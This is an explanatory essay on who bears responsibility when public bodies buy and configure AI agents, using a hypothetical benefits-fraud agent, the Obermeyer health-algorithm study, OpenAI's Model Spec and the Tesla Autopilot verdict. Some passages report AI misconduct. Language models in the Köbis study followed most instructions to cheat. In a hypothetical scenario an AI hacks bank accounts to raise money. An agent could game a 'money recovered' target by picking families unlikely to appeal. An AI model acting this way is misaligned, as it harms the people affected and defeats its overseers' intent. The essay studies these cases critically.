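On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September.

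Anthropic's argument from its knowledge of the model supports the limit on autonomous warfare better than the limit on surveillance. A model's maker is well placed to judge whether the model is reliable enough for a task. But Anthropic's case for the surveillance limit rested partly on what surveillance the law ought to allow, and a model's maker has no special authority on that question. The government's word "veto" exaggerates Anthropic's power, since the company could neither watch nor stop a use it had forbidden. The government's stronger point is that a buyer who depends on future versions of a model also depends on the supplier's future choices.

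### Rules for public buyers

US federal agencies have rules on most of the six terms, though these rules don't bind a city spending its own money. M-25-22, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, covers AI purchases outside national security systems. It directs agencies to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and move their data to another supplier, and that require the seller to notify them before adding new AI features. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires testing before use and human oversight for "high-impact" AI. A third, from December 2025, adds terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality for language models.

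The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, covers national security systems. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of a system that US forces depend on, or disable, degrade or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum gives the buyer far more control over updates and limits on use than M-25-22 does. It also leaves commanders and heads of agencies accountable for lawful use, so they will have fewer grounds to blame a supplier.

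In the European Union, a community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model contract clauses in 2025, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover subjects such as risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. They are voluntary and leave payment, liability and intellectual property to the main contract. A buyer may also take on legal duties of its own, for instance if it changes a system's intended purpose.

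The IEEE's standard 3119, also from 2025, describes a process for governments that buy AI. The process runs from defining the problem, through evaluating the seller and its product, to writing and monitoring the contract. The standard is also voluntary, but it is the only one of these documents that treats the decision to buy and the contract terms as parts of one process.

### Legal review of weapons

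Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty applies to the states that joined the treaty, and only a minority of them are known to carry out such reviews regularly.

The United States did not join, but its own policy requires legal reviews. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The department issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The June 2026 memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days.

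It is hard to tell how much difference the senior review has made. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review, as they can for urgent military need. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A law listed in AGORA as *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* expanded the information Congress must receive about waivers to include legal reviews.

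AI makes the legal review of a weapon harder because reviewers examine one version of it. If the supplier later replaces the model inside the weapon, their conclusion may no longer hold. A contract that gives the buyer control over updates can therefore also help keep the review valid.

### How much the purchase matters

There is little direct evidence that better contract terms make AI systems behave better. Many of the rules are recent, and most contracts are confidential. Comparing buyers would also be difficult, because a buyer that insists on good terms is probably careful in other ways.

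Terms that shape the product itself seem more dependable than terms that only forbid something, although three cases are weak evidence. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. According to the California ruling, Anthropic and its partners then worked to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The choice of version changed what the system did. In Michigan, what the agency ordered became part of the software. The ban on autonomous warfare, by contrast, put no technical obstacle in the department's way.

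The decision to buy affects more people than any other choice in the benefits office, because it applies to every family the agent will ever assess. The buyer's degree of moral responsibility depends on what it could have found out. A buyer often knows least about the system's behaviour before signing, but that is also when it can most easily demand tests and walk away if the seller refuses. This weakens the excuse "I couldn't have known". A small city that has to accept a large company's standard terms is in a worse position, though it can still decline to give the product power over payments.

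The office can also decide in stages. It could run the agent alongside its caseworkers for three months, without the power to stop payments, and pay for that power only if fewer than 2% of the agent's flags prove wrong. The trial would cost money and delay any savings, but the office could then base its decision on evidence from its own claims.

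## Setting the objective

Someone has to set the agent's objective, whether the office buys it outright or starts with a trial. The city wants to stop paying people who cheat, keep paying everyone else, and correct mistakes before they do damage. The director chose "money recovered" as the objective, which is easy to measure and sounds like what the city wants, but doesn't fully capture these aims.

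### From an aim to an objective

Engineers have several ways to turn an aim into something a machine can pursue:

- **Target variable.** A program that learns from past records needs a quantity to predict, such as the amount the office recovered on each old claim. It learns which features of a claim go with a high amount and scores new claims accordingly.
- **Reward.** In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a number that rates the result. Training makes the actions that earned high numbers more likely.
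- **Written specification.** A developer describes in prose how a model should behave and trains the model to follow the description.
- **Prompt.** Someone tells a finished model in ordinary language what to do.

One agent may involve all of these. The benefits agent could combine a fraud-scoring model, trained to predict a target variable, with a language model. The language model's developer would have shaped it through rewards and a written specification, and the city would then prompt it.

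The director probably leaves the translation to others. An engineer at the integrator might define "money recovered" as the month-end total of suspended payments, because the payment system already reports that figure. Under this definition, a suspension counts as a success before anyone knows whether it was right, and the director may never hear that the engineer chose it.

### How a stand-in departs from the aim

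The total value of suspended payments is only a stand-in for the city's aim and can rank options in the wrong order. Suppose the integrator offers two versions of the agent, and every claim pays $1,000 a month. Version A suspends 60 claims, of which 57 are fraudulent. Version B suspends 120, of which 70 are fraudulent.

| Monthly measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| All suspended payments | $60,000 | $120,000 |
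| Fraudulent payments stopped | $57,000 | $70,000 |
| Payments withheld from innocent families | $3,000 | $50,000 |
| Fraud stopped minus money wrongly withheld | $54,000 | $20,000 |
| The same difference, as the office's records show it | $58,000 | $100,000 |

Version B is twice as good by the director's measure. It stops $13,000 more fraud, but it also withholds $47,000 more from innocent families, so subtracting the money wrongly withheld reverses the ranking.

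The last row shows why a better formula may not be enough. The office learns that a suspension was wrong only if the family appeals. If one of the three innocent families under version A appeals successfully, and ten of the 50 under version B, the office still counts two innocent families as fraud under A and 40 under B, so version B looks better again. The office could avoid this by having an independent reviewer examine a random sample of suspensions, whether or not anyone appealed.

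A stand-in can also become a worse measure of the real goal once people or machines try to raise it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. An agent rewarded for suspending payments might learn to pick families who rarely appeal. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which ride-sharing algorithms tasked with maximising profit urged drivers to relocate, which created artificial surge pricing.

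### Changing only the target

The effect of an objective is usually hard to isolate, because organisations with different objectives also have different data, software and staff. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) came close. It examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

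The aim was to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The algorithm's target variable was the cost of each patient's care in the following year, which seems sensible because sick people generally cost more to treat. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients and did not use race as an input.

But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include barriers to reaching care, discrimination and distrust of the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

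Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on one hospital's records. They used the same inputs and the same method for each model and changed only the quantity it had to predict. For each model, they looked at the roughly 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Target variable | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
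|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Since everything else was the same, the choice of target explains the differences. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. A buyer who compared the models only on how well they predicted costs or illness would have seen much smaller differences. (The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a separate simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.)

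Doctors could have corrected the algorithm's choices, because they decided whether to enrol many of the patients it flagged. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have produced 26.9%. The doctors' judgment therefore made much less difference than a new target would have.

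The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together with the researchers, it tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost and left the rest of the model as it was. By their measure, this reduced the bias by 84%.

These experiments show which patients each model would select, not whether anyone became healthier. The number of chronic conditions is also a stand-in for health, since a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to study how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a model identifies when its target is a stand-in.

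Comparing targets doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that could identify the least biased of the three targets from the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. A city could make a similar comparison before it commits to "money recovered" as its target.

The manufacturer's choice of target had a large effect, but the manufacturer's moral responsibility is less clear. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable and note that the whole industry predicted costs, as did many non-profit hospitals and public agencies. A developer that made the same choice today would have a much weaker excuse, because the problem is now well known.

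### Layers of instruction

The health-care algorithm had one target, which its manufacturer chose, but a general-purpose agent takes direction from several parties at once. A good example is OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, updated on 29 October 2026.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an arrangement with three layers. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers, OpenAI's term for those who build products on its models, direct their applications within those boundaries. Users direct the model's work, subject to OpenAI's boundaries and the developers' directions. In the benefits office, the developers would be the integrator and the city.

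If the benefits agent ran on an OpenAI model, its instructions might look like this:

1. OpenAI's published principles ask the model to minimise harm and be honest.
2. The city's standing instructions tell the agent to maximise money recovered and to wait for a caseworker's approval before it suspends a payment.
3. The caseworker asks the agent to work through the day's claims.

The Spec's "chain of command" explains which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. If the caseworker tells the agent to skip the approval step to save time, the agent should refuse, because the city's instructions limit what she can ask for.

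The city's instructions do not mention innocent families, so the model is supposed to use judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. The update organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the Spec, minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes attention to the people it affects. A model that fully lived up to these values would hesitate before suspending a family's payments on weak evidence, even though the director had asked only for money.

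This judgment has limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company's models should follow the chain of command and not pursue "benefiting humanity" on their own. An agent that found the city's fraud policy too harsh should therefore not quietly replace it with a milder one. Under the Spec, models should also stay open to correction and not evade monitoring or shutdown, as the German news site KIberblick reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

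The city would be unwise to rely on these principles alone. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the document solid overall but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach neither the model nor the reader what to do in hard cases. "Money recovered" is probably a hard case, because it is a lawful aim for a public body and the harm comes only from how far the agent takes it.

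Layers also give everyone a reason to leave the limits to someone else. OpenAI can't know the city's households, so it leaves the details to the city. The director may assume that a well-trained model won't harm anyone, and the caseworker may assume that the director and OpenAI have both thought about it. The city is best placed to write the limits down because it knows the families and controls the standing instructions.

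### Rules, examples and goals

The way a person sets an objective can also affect what that person asks for. Köbis and colleagues tested this with a game often used to measure cheating. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by overreporting. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and the maximum was 60.

Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a simple program and gave it instructions in one of three ways. A second study, with 801 participants, made delegation optional and produced very similar results. The share of people who chose complete honesty was:

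- about 95% when people reported the rolls themselves;
- about 75% when they wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 3, report 6";
- about 50% when they chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program;
- about 15% when they set a goal on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The researchers' explanation is that people like to avoid seeing themselves as cheats. They can turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to the machine, without spelling out the lie as they would have to in a false rule. This can't fully explain the results, because even explicit rules lowered honesty by 20 percentage points, which the researchers had not expected.

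The dial may account for some of the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. The main findings held when the researchers used the reported numbers instead of these categories, but having five compromise settings may still have led people to compromise. The stakes were also only 25 cents.

Most people now instruct agents in ordinary language, as 390 people did in a later study using the same game. About 25% said they had asked for some cheating, which is similar to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. On this evidence, a director who has to write a full instruction may be less likely to ask for something improper than one who moves a slider labelled "recovery".

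The language models tested were more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat. People complied with only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing lost them money. Four language models complied with about 95% of such instructions in the dice game and about 60% in a tax-reporting task. These models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

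A warning reduced the models' compliance most when it banned the specific misconduct and came at the end of the user's request. General reminders about fairness and integrity were less effective, as were warnings in the standing instructions. If current agents are at all similar, the instruction "do not suspend a payment on the score alone" would protect families better than a general commitment to care.

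Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a whole group shares a risk. It also describes an older experiment, by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people who chose a human agent to share out money tended to pick the agents who would give away the least. People therefore use human agents, as well as machines, to do what they would rather not do themselves.

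### How people judge the person who set the goal

After something goes wrong, other people have to decide how much the person who set the goal contributed to it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US to judge an invented case in which a man who wants to fund a political campaign uses a popular AI system, and the system hacks hundreds of bank accounts.

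In one version of the scenario, a user tells an AI system to get money by breaking into bank accounts, so he sets both the goal and the means. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the system decides to hack the bank. In a third, he only mentions his plans, and the system chooses both the goal and the means. About 160 participants each read one version and rated from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI system had caused the losses. Later participants read versions that included the system's developer.

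| What the user set | Developer's conduct | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and means | Not mentioned | 82 | 62.2 | – |
| Goal only | Not mentioned | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| Neither | Not mentioned | 48 | 78.1 | – |
| Goal and means | Found the danger in tests but released the system | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Goal only | Failed to test the system properly | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |

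Whichever chose the means, the user or the AI system, seemed the greater cause and was rated more to blame. Whether the system also chose the goal made almost no difference.

However, the two men differed in their intentions as well as in how much they specified. The man who specified the means ordered a crime, and the story called him malicious, while the man who specified only a goal asked for nothing wrong. Participants may have responded more to the second man's innocent intentions than to how much he left open. A version in which the user specified lawful means that turned out to be harmful would help separate the two effects.

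The rating of the user who had set only a goal fell from 50.9 to 38.1 when a negligent developer was added to the story, while the AI system's rating did not change significantly. The drop is odd because the new story also said that this user had left the system unsupervised while he went shopping, which ought to count against him. One possible reason is that participants now thought the hack more likely to have happened without him. Adding a careless developer did not similarly lower the rating of the user who ordered the crime.

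### Whether an open-ended goal is an excuse

Carro and Lagnado say they are describing how people judge, not how people should judge. Their findings still matter in practice because courts often rely on common sense about causes. But another of their experiments is a reason not to treat such ratings as a guide to what people deserve. When the story described the same AI system as two parts, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans, the rating of the user who had set only a goal fell from 50.9 to 25. He had done the same thing in both versions, and his share of responsibility cannot depend on how many parts the software has.

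They also argue that the results conflict with the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants kept assigning humans a causal role. But this shows only that people look for someone to hold responsible, while the philosophers are asking whether anyone meets the conditions for responsibility.

The user's request was a cause of the hack whether he asked for money or for a robbery, so causal responsibility doesn't explain the moral difference between the two requests either. That difference must depend on what he could foresee and how much care he owed.

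The man who asked for money has a fair excuse on both points. He was using a popular assistant for what must have seemed an ordinary request, and he had no particular reason to expect a crime. His excuse will weaken as people learn more about the means agents sometimes choose.

The director has less of an excuse. "Money recovered" gives the agent a precise number to raise but sets no limits on how the agent may raise it. The director was giving the agent power over people's income, had time to think about this, and could have asked the integrator what would count as "recovered". Wrongful suspensions are the most obvious risk of such a system, so leaving out any limit was a failure of care in its own right, although the director never intended to harm anyone.

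A person can also leave a goal open on purpose. A director who suspects that some of the savings will come from innocent families, but prefers not to know, gets the savings and can still claim ignorance. The dice game suggests that people in this position often have a fair idea of what will happen. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what the program would do after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were accurate. Such a director seems at least as blameworthy as one who gives the order openly, and is harder to catch because there is no order to find. The researchers recommend against interfaces that make it easier to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction.

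Users don't need to list every bad way an agent could reach a goal. Nobody could, and an agent would be of little use if they had to try. How much a user should spell out depends on what the agent can do. A user can safely leave a lot open if the agent only drafts letters, but should at least rule out serious harms that are easy to foresee if it can stop a family's income. Guarding against stranger failures, such as a bank robbery in response to a harmless request, is mainly the job of the model's developer, who can test for them. A developer who neglects this deserves blame, but the user is still responsible for their own carelessness.

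Explicit instructions do not guarantee a good result. Michigan's fraud system followed explicit rules and still accused thousands of innocent people. But explicit instructions help in assigning responsibility because they show what somebody decided.

The director could have written: "Stop fraudulent payments. Suspend a claim only when the file contains evidence that would convince a caseworker, and report each month how many suspensions in a random sample were wrong." If an innocent family had then lost its income because the agent did badly on households nobody had tested it on, the director would have been much less responsible, and more of the responsibility would have fallen on the manager who let the agent handle those households' claims.

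## Choosing where and on whom the system is used

The manager's decision to extend the benefits agent to a new type of household could lead it to mostly cut off innocent families instead of mostly catching fraud. This could happen even though the agent's software, including its objective and threshold, stayed the same and the caseworker still approved each suspension.

### The same agent on different households

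Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose the agent flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 2% of honest ones, wherever the office uses it. One claim in ten is fraudulent among the households in the original tests, compared with one in a hundred among the new households.

| | Tested households | New households |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 800 | 80 |
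| Honest claims flagged | 180 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | 71% |

The agent flags about as many honest families in both groups, but the second group has a far lower base rate, which is the share of claims that are fraudulent. In practice the agent would probably also make more mistakes on the new households. If their irregular incomes led it to flag 5% of honest claims instead of 2%, 86% of its flags would be wrong.

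Whether staff catch the system's mistakes depends partly on which kinds of cases they know. A caseworker who has spent years on claims from salaried families may notice at once that a flag is mistaken, but not know what a seasonal worker's payslips normally look like. Mistakes also do more harm in some places than in others, since a family without savings may lose its home after a month without benefits. An error rate that the office could accept for letters asking for documents may be far too high for suspending benefits.

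### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Hospitals have measured what can happen when a system is used somewhere other than where it was developed. Epic, a US company that sells health-record software, offered a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which it had developed on records from three health systems. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

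Epic had reported that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a common measure, the probability that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. In Michigan the model scored 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis.

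The move to a new hospital may not explain the whole drop, because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined the onset of sepsis differently. Lyons and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using one method of measurement across nine hospitals in a single US network, and they found that the model's performance still varied. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

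### Designed operating conditions

Developers design every system for particular conditions. For driving systems, engineers call these the operational design domain. The definition in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) includes limits on surroundings, geography and time of day, and road features that must be present or absent. For the benefits agent, the equivalent would be a list of the household types, income patterns and documents it handles acceptably.

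A developer can write such a limit in a manual or build it into the product. A written limit works only if the user reads it, remembers it and chooses to obey. A built-in limit doesn't need the user's cooperation, but it also blocks harmless uses. Some products apply a limit but let the user override it.

The benefits agent's seller might state in the manual that it tested the agent only on salaried households, but let the software accept any claim. The manager then chooses which claims to send it. Uber made a similar choice in Tempe when it tested its own software on a road where jaywalking was foreseeable.

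### The crash on Card Sound Road

A lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida was partly about this difference between written and enforced limits. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined cruise control, which adjusts speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The industry classes such a system as Level 2, meaning the driver must watch the road and remain in control throughout.

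McGee was on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a two-lane rural road with curves, unpaved shoulders and almost no lighting. The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph there. He overrode it by pressing the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, but the automatic steering stayed on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the impact, giving only a visual alert.

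McGee accepted much of the blame. He said he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and that he knew it was his job to stop at the sign. But he said he had expected the car not to hit a parked vehicle.

### What Tesla could have restricted

In the owner's manual, Tesla described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". Card Sound Road was neither, yet drivers could switch Autopilot on there. The pre-trial order describes several other limits that Tesla enforced more strictly:

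| Condition | What the car did |
|---|---|
| Seatbelt unfastened, door open, headlights off or speed above 90 mph | Made Autosteer and cruise control unavailable |
| Driver ignored repeated warnings to hold the wheel | Locked Autopilot for the rest of the drive |
| Road was not a highway or limited-access road | Allowed Autopilot, with a speed limit that the driver could override |

Tesla could probably have enforced the limit on roads as well. According to Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the victims, the car could identify the class of road from its location and had a setting that made Autosteer unavailable. After investigating an earlier fatal crash involving Autopilot, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

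The lockout was easy to get around. In the three months he owned the car, McGee triggered it 23 times. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot, which took two and a half minutes on average. He had already done this once on the day of the crash and was one warning away from another lockout. The car recorded all this, but Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Tesla later introduced week-long suspensions for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

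Tesla (2025) defended the lack of a road restriction in a post-trial motion. It pointed out that more than 70 models had driver-assistance systems in 2019 and argued that only one, a Cadillac, confined its system to particular roads. Moore had said that at least two other manufacturers restricted theirs. Tesla argued that the Cadillac needed stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Autopilot followed lane markings with cameras and did not depend on detailed maps. Tesla said that a map-based restriction would have taken a useful safety feature away from careful drivers on excluded roads.

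### The verdict and the appeal

Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in a Florida state court. Tesla moved the case to federal court, which later combined it with a separate suit by Angulo. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could activate it on roads it was not designed to handle, as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

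In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, although McGee had already settled with the victims and so was not a defendant. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July 2026, with the appeal still pending, the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

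The jury's percentages may also affect the punitive damages. Florida law generally caps these at three times a claimant's compensatory damages. Judge Bloom calculated the cap from the full $129 million, so the $200 million award fell well below it. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that the court should use only Tesla's 33% share, which would lower the cap to about $128 million.

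### What the percentages measure

The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility for the accident to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. Those shares correspond only roughly to McGee's failure to take over and Tesla's choice to let him use Autopilot on that road. The case against Tesla also concerned how the car monitored drivers, why it did not brake and what warnings Tesla gave. McGee's share also covers his speeding and his decision to use Autopilot there, as well as the phone. Nobody knows how the jury would have divided the percentages among these separate choices.

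The shares of fault are legally meant to divide compensation, and they don't measure how much safer a different choice would have made the road. If McGee would have kept his eyes up without Autopilot, a road restriction would have prevented the whole crash, not a third of it. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, his inattention and the missing restriction would then each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

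The percentages are also a poor guide to blame. The jury decided punitive damages separately, under instructions that defined gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounted to "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla was the only party punished, although it had the smaller share of responsibility. Both decisions also depended on this particular jury. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages in a similar case, *Tesla v. Banner*.

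The same split of responsibility can also have very different effects depending on who sues. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that in most fatal Autopilot crashes the driver is the one who dies. If McGee had been the victim and the jury had divided responsibility the same way, his side would have recovered nothing under the law in most states.

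### Changing a system's purpose under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives new duties to a user who takes a system beyond its intended purpose. The Act distinguishes a provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses it. Providers of "high-risk" systems have the heavier duties, including managing risks, documenting the system and showing that it meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it.

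Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Suppose a European city buys a general office assistant to summarise letters and then uses it to decide who keeps their benefits. Decisions about public benefits are on the Act's high-risk list, so the city would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would generally have to supply the information and technical help the city needs, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

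The rule applies less clearly to the manager's choice. A fraud agent that decides on benefits is already high-risk, so adding a new type of household does not change its status. The city might still become the provider if the extension counted as a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original provider had not planned for and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. That would depend partly on how precisely the seller had described the intended purpose. Under the Act, sales material and public statements help define that purpose along with the instructions, so a seller cannot easily advertise a use and exclude it in the manual.

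These rules have little practical effect yet. Under a July 2026 amendment, most duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Whether developers should foresee misuse

Tesla argues more broadly that no manufacturer can foresee and prevent every misuse. Even a seatbelt may make some drivers careless, and a company that has to pay for the harm they cause might leave out features that protect everyone else. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that juries judge with hindsight, so a safety feature that was rare in 2019 may have looked like an obvious thing to include by 2025.

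These are good reasons not to hold developers responsible for everything their customers do. They are strongest against the claim that the car should have braked. Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided this crash at that speed, and that cars that braked for objects outside their lane would also have braked for hazards that weren't there.

The arguments are weaker on the choice of road. Florida's legal test is how safely a product performs when people use it "as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The Chamber's brief quotes this test in full but keeps only "as intended" when it sums up a manufacturer's duty. Tesla could foresee that people would use Autopilot on ordinary roads, because it had programmed a lower speed for those roads. The EU's Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse.

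It is less certain that a road restriction would have saved Benavides Leon. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and according to Tesla his hands had been on the wheel for at least 20 seconds. Moore conceded that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers have at the same junction, but thought a driver who had to steer would more likely have been watching the road. A reader could therefore think Tesla was wrong to allow Autopilot there and still doubt that this caused her death.

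A reasonable standard would require developers to foresee kinds of use, not every instance, and to restrict a dangerous kind when the product can detect it and the restriction would barely hinder careful users. The seller of the benefits agent can't list every household whose claim the agent might handle. But it could make the agent set aside claims of any type missing from its test records until a named person confirms that the office has tested that type. The manager could still extend the agent to a new type of claim by confirming a test, but if he confirmed one that never took place, most of the blame for the resulting wrongful suspensions would be his.

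## Thresholds, defaults and permissions

After the manager chooses the households, someone has to configure the agent for them. A threshold is the score at which a system acts, such as the risk score above which the benefits agent flags a claim. A default is the setting that applies unless someone changes it. A permission lets an agent do something without asking first, such as read a file, send a letter or stop a payment. A setting can be more than one of these. For example, if the analyst keeps the threshold that came with the product, that threshold is also a default.

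### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory deals with decisions in which the same evidence fits two explanations. Suppose the agent gives every claim a risk score. The scores of honest claims form a bell curve, with most of them close to the average. The scores of fraudulent claims form a second bell curve with a higher average. The curves overlap because some honest families have untidy records and some people who cheat have tidy ones.

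The analyst has to set a threshold on this scale. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that people facing such overlapping signals cannot miss fewer targets without raising more false alarms.

Suppose 100 of the office's 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the centres of the two curves are two standard deviations apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of a bell curve's width). The table gives the threshold in standard deviations above the centre of the honest claims' curve.

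| Threshold | Frauds caught | Honest claims wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 1,571 | 95% |
| 2 | 50 | 225 | 82% |
| 3 | 16 | 13 | 46% |

At a threshold of 1, the office catches most of the fraud, but 19 out of 20 flagged claims are honest. At 3, it wrongly flags very few families but misses 84 of the 100 fraudulent claims. The threshold also determines the caseworker's workload, since she gets six times as many cases at 1 as at 2.

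The analyst can only choose among the trade-offs in this table, but the seller could improve them by improving the agent's scoring. If the curves were three standard deviations apart, a threshold of 2 would catch the same 84 frauds with 225 wrongful flags instead of 1,571.

### The best threshold

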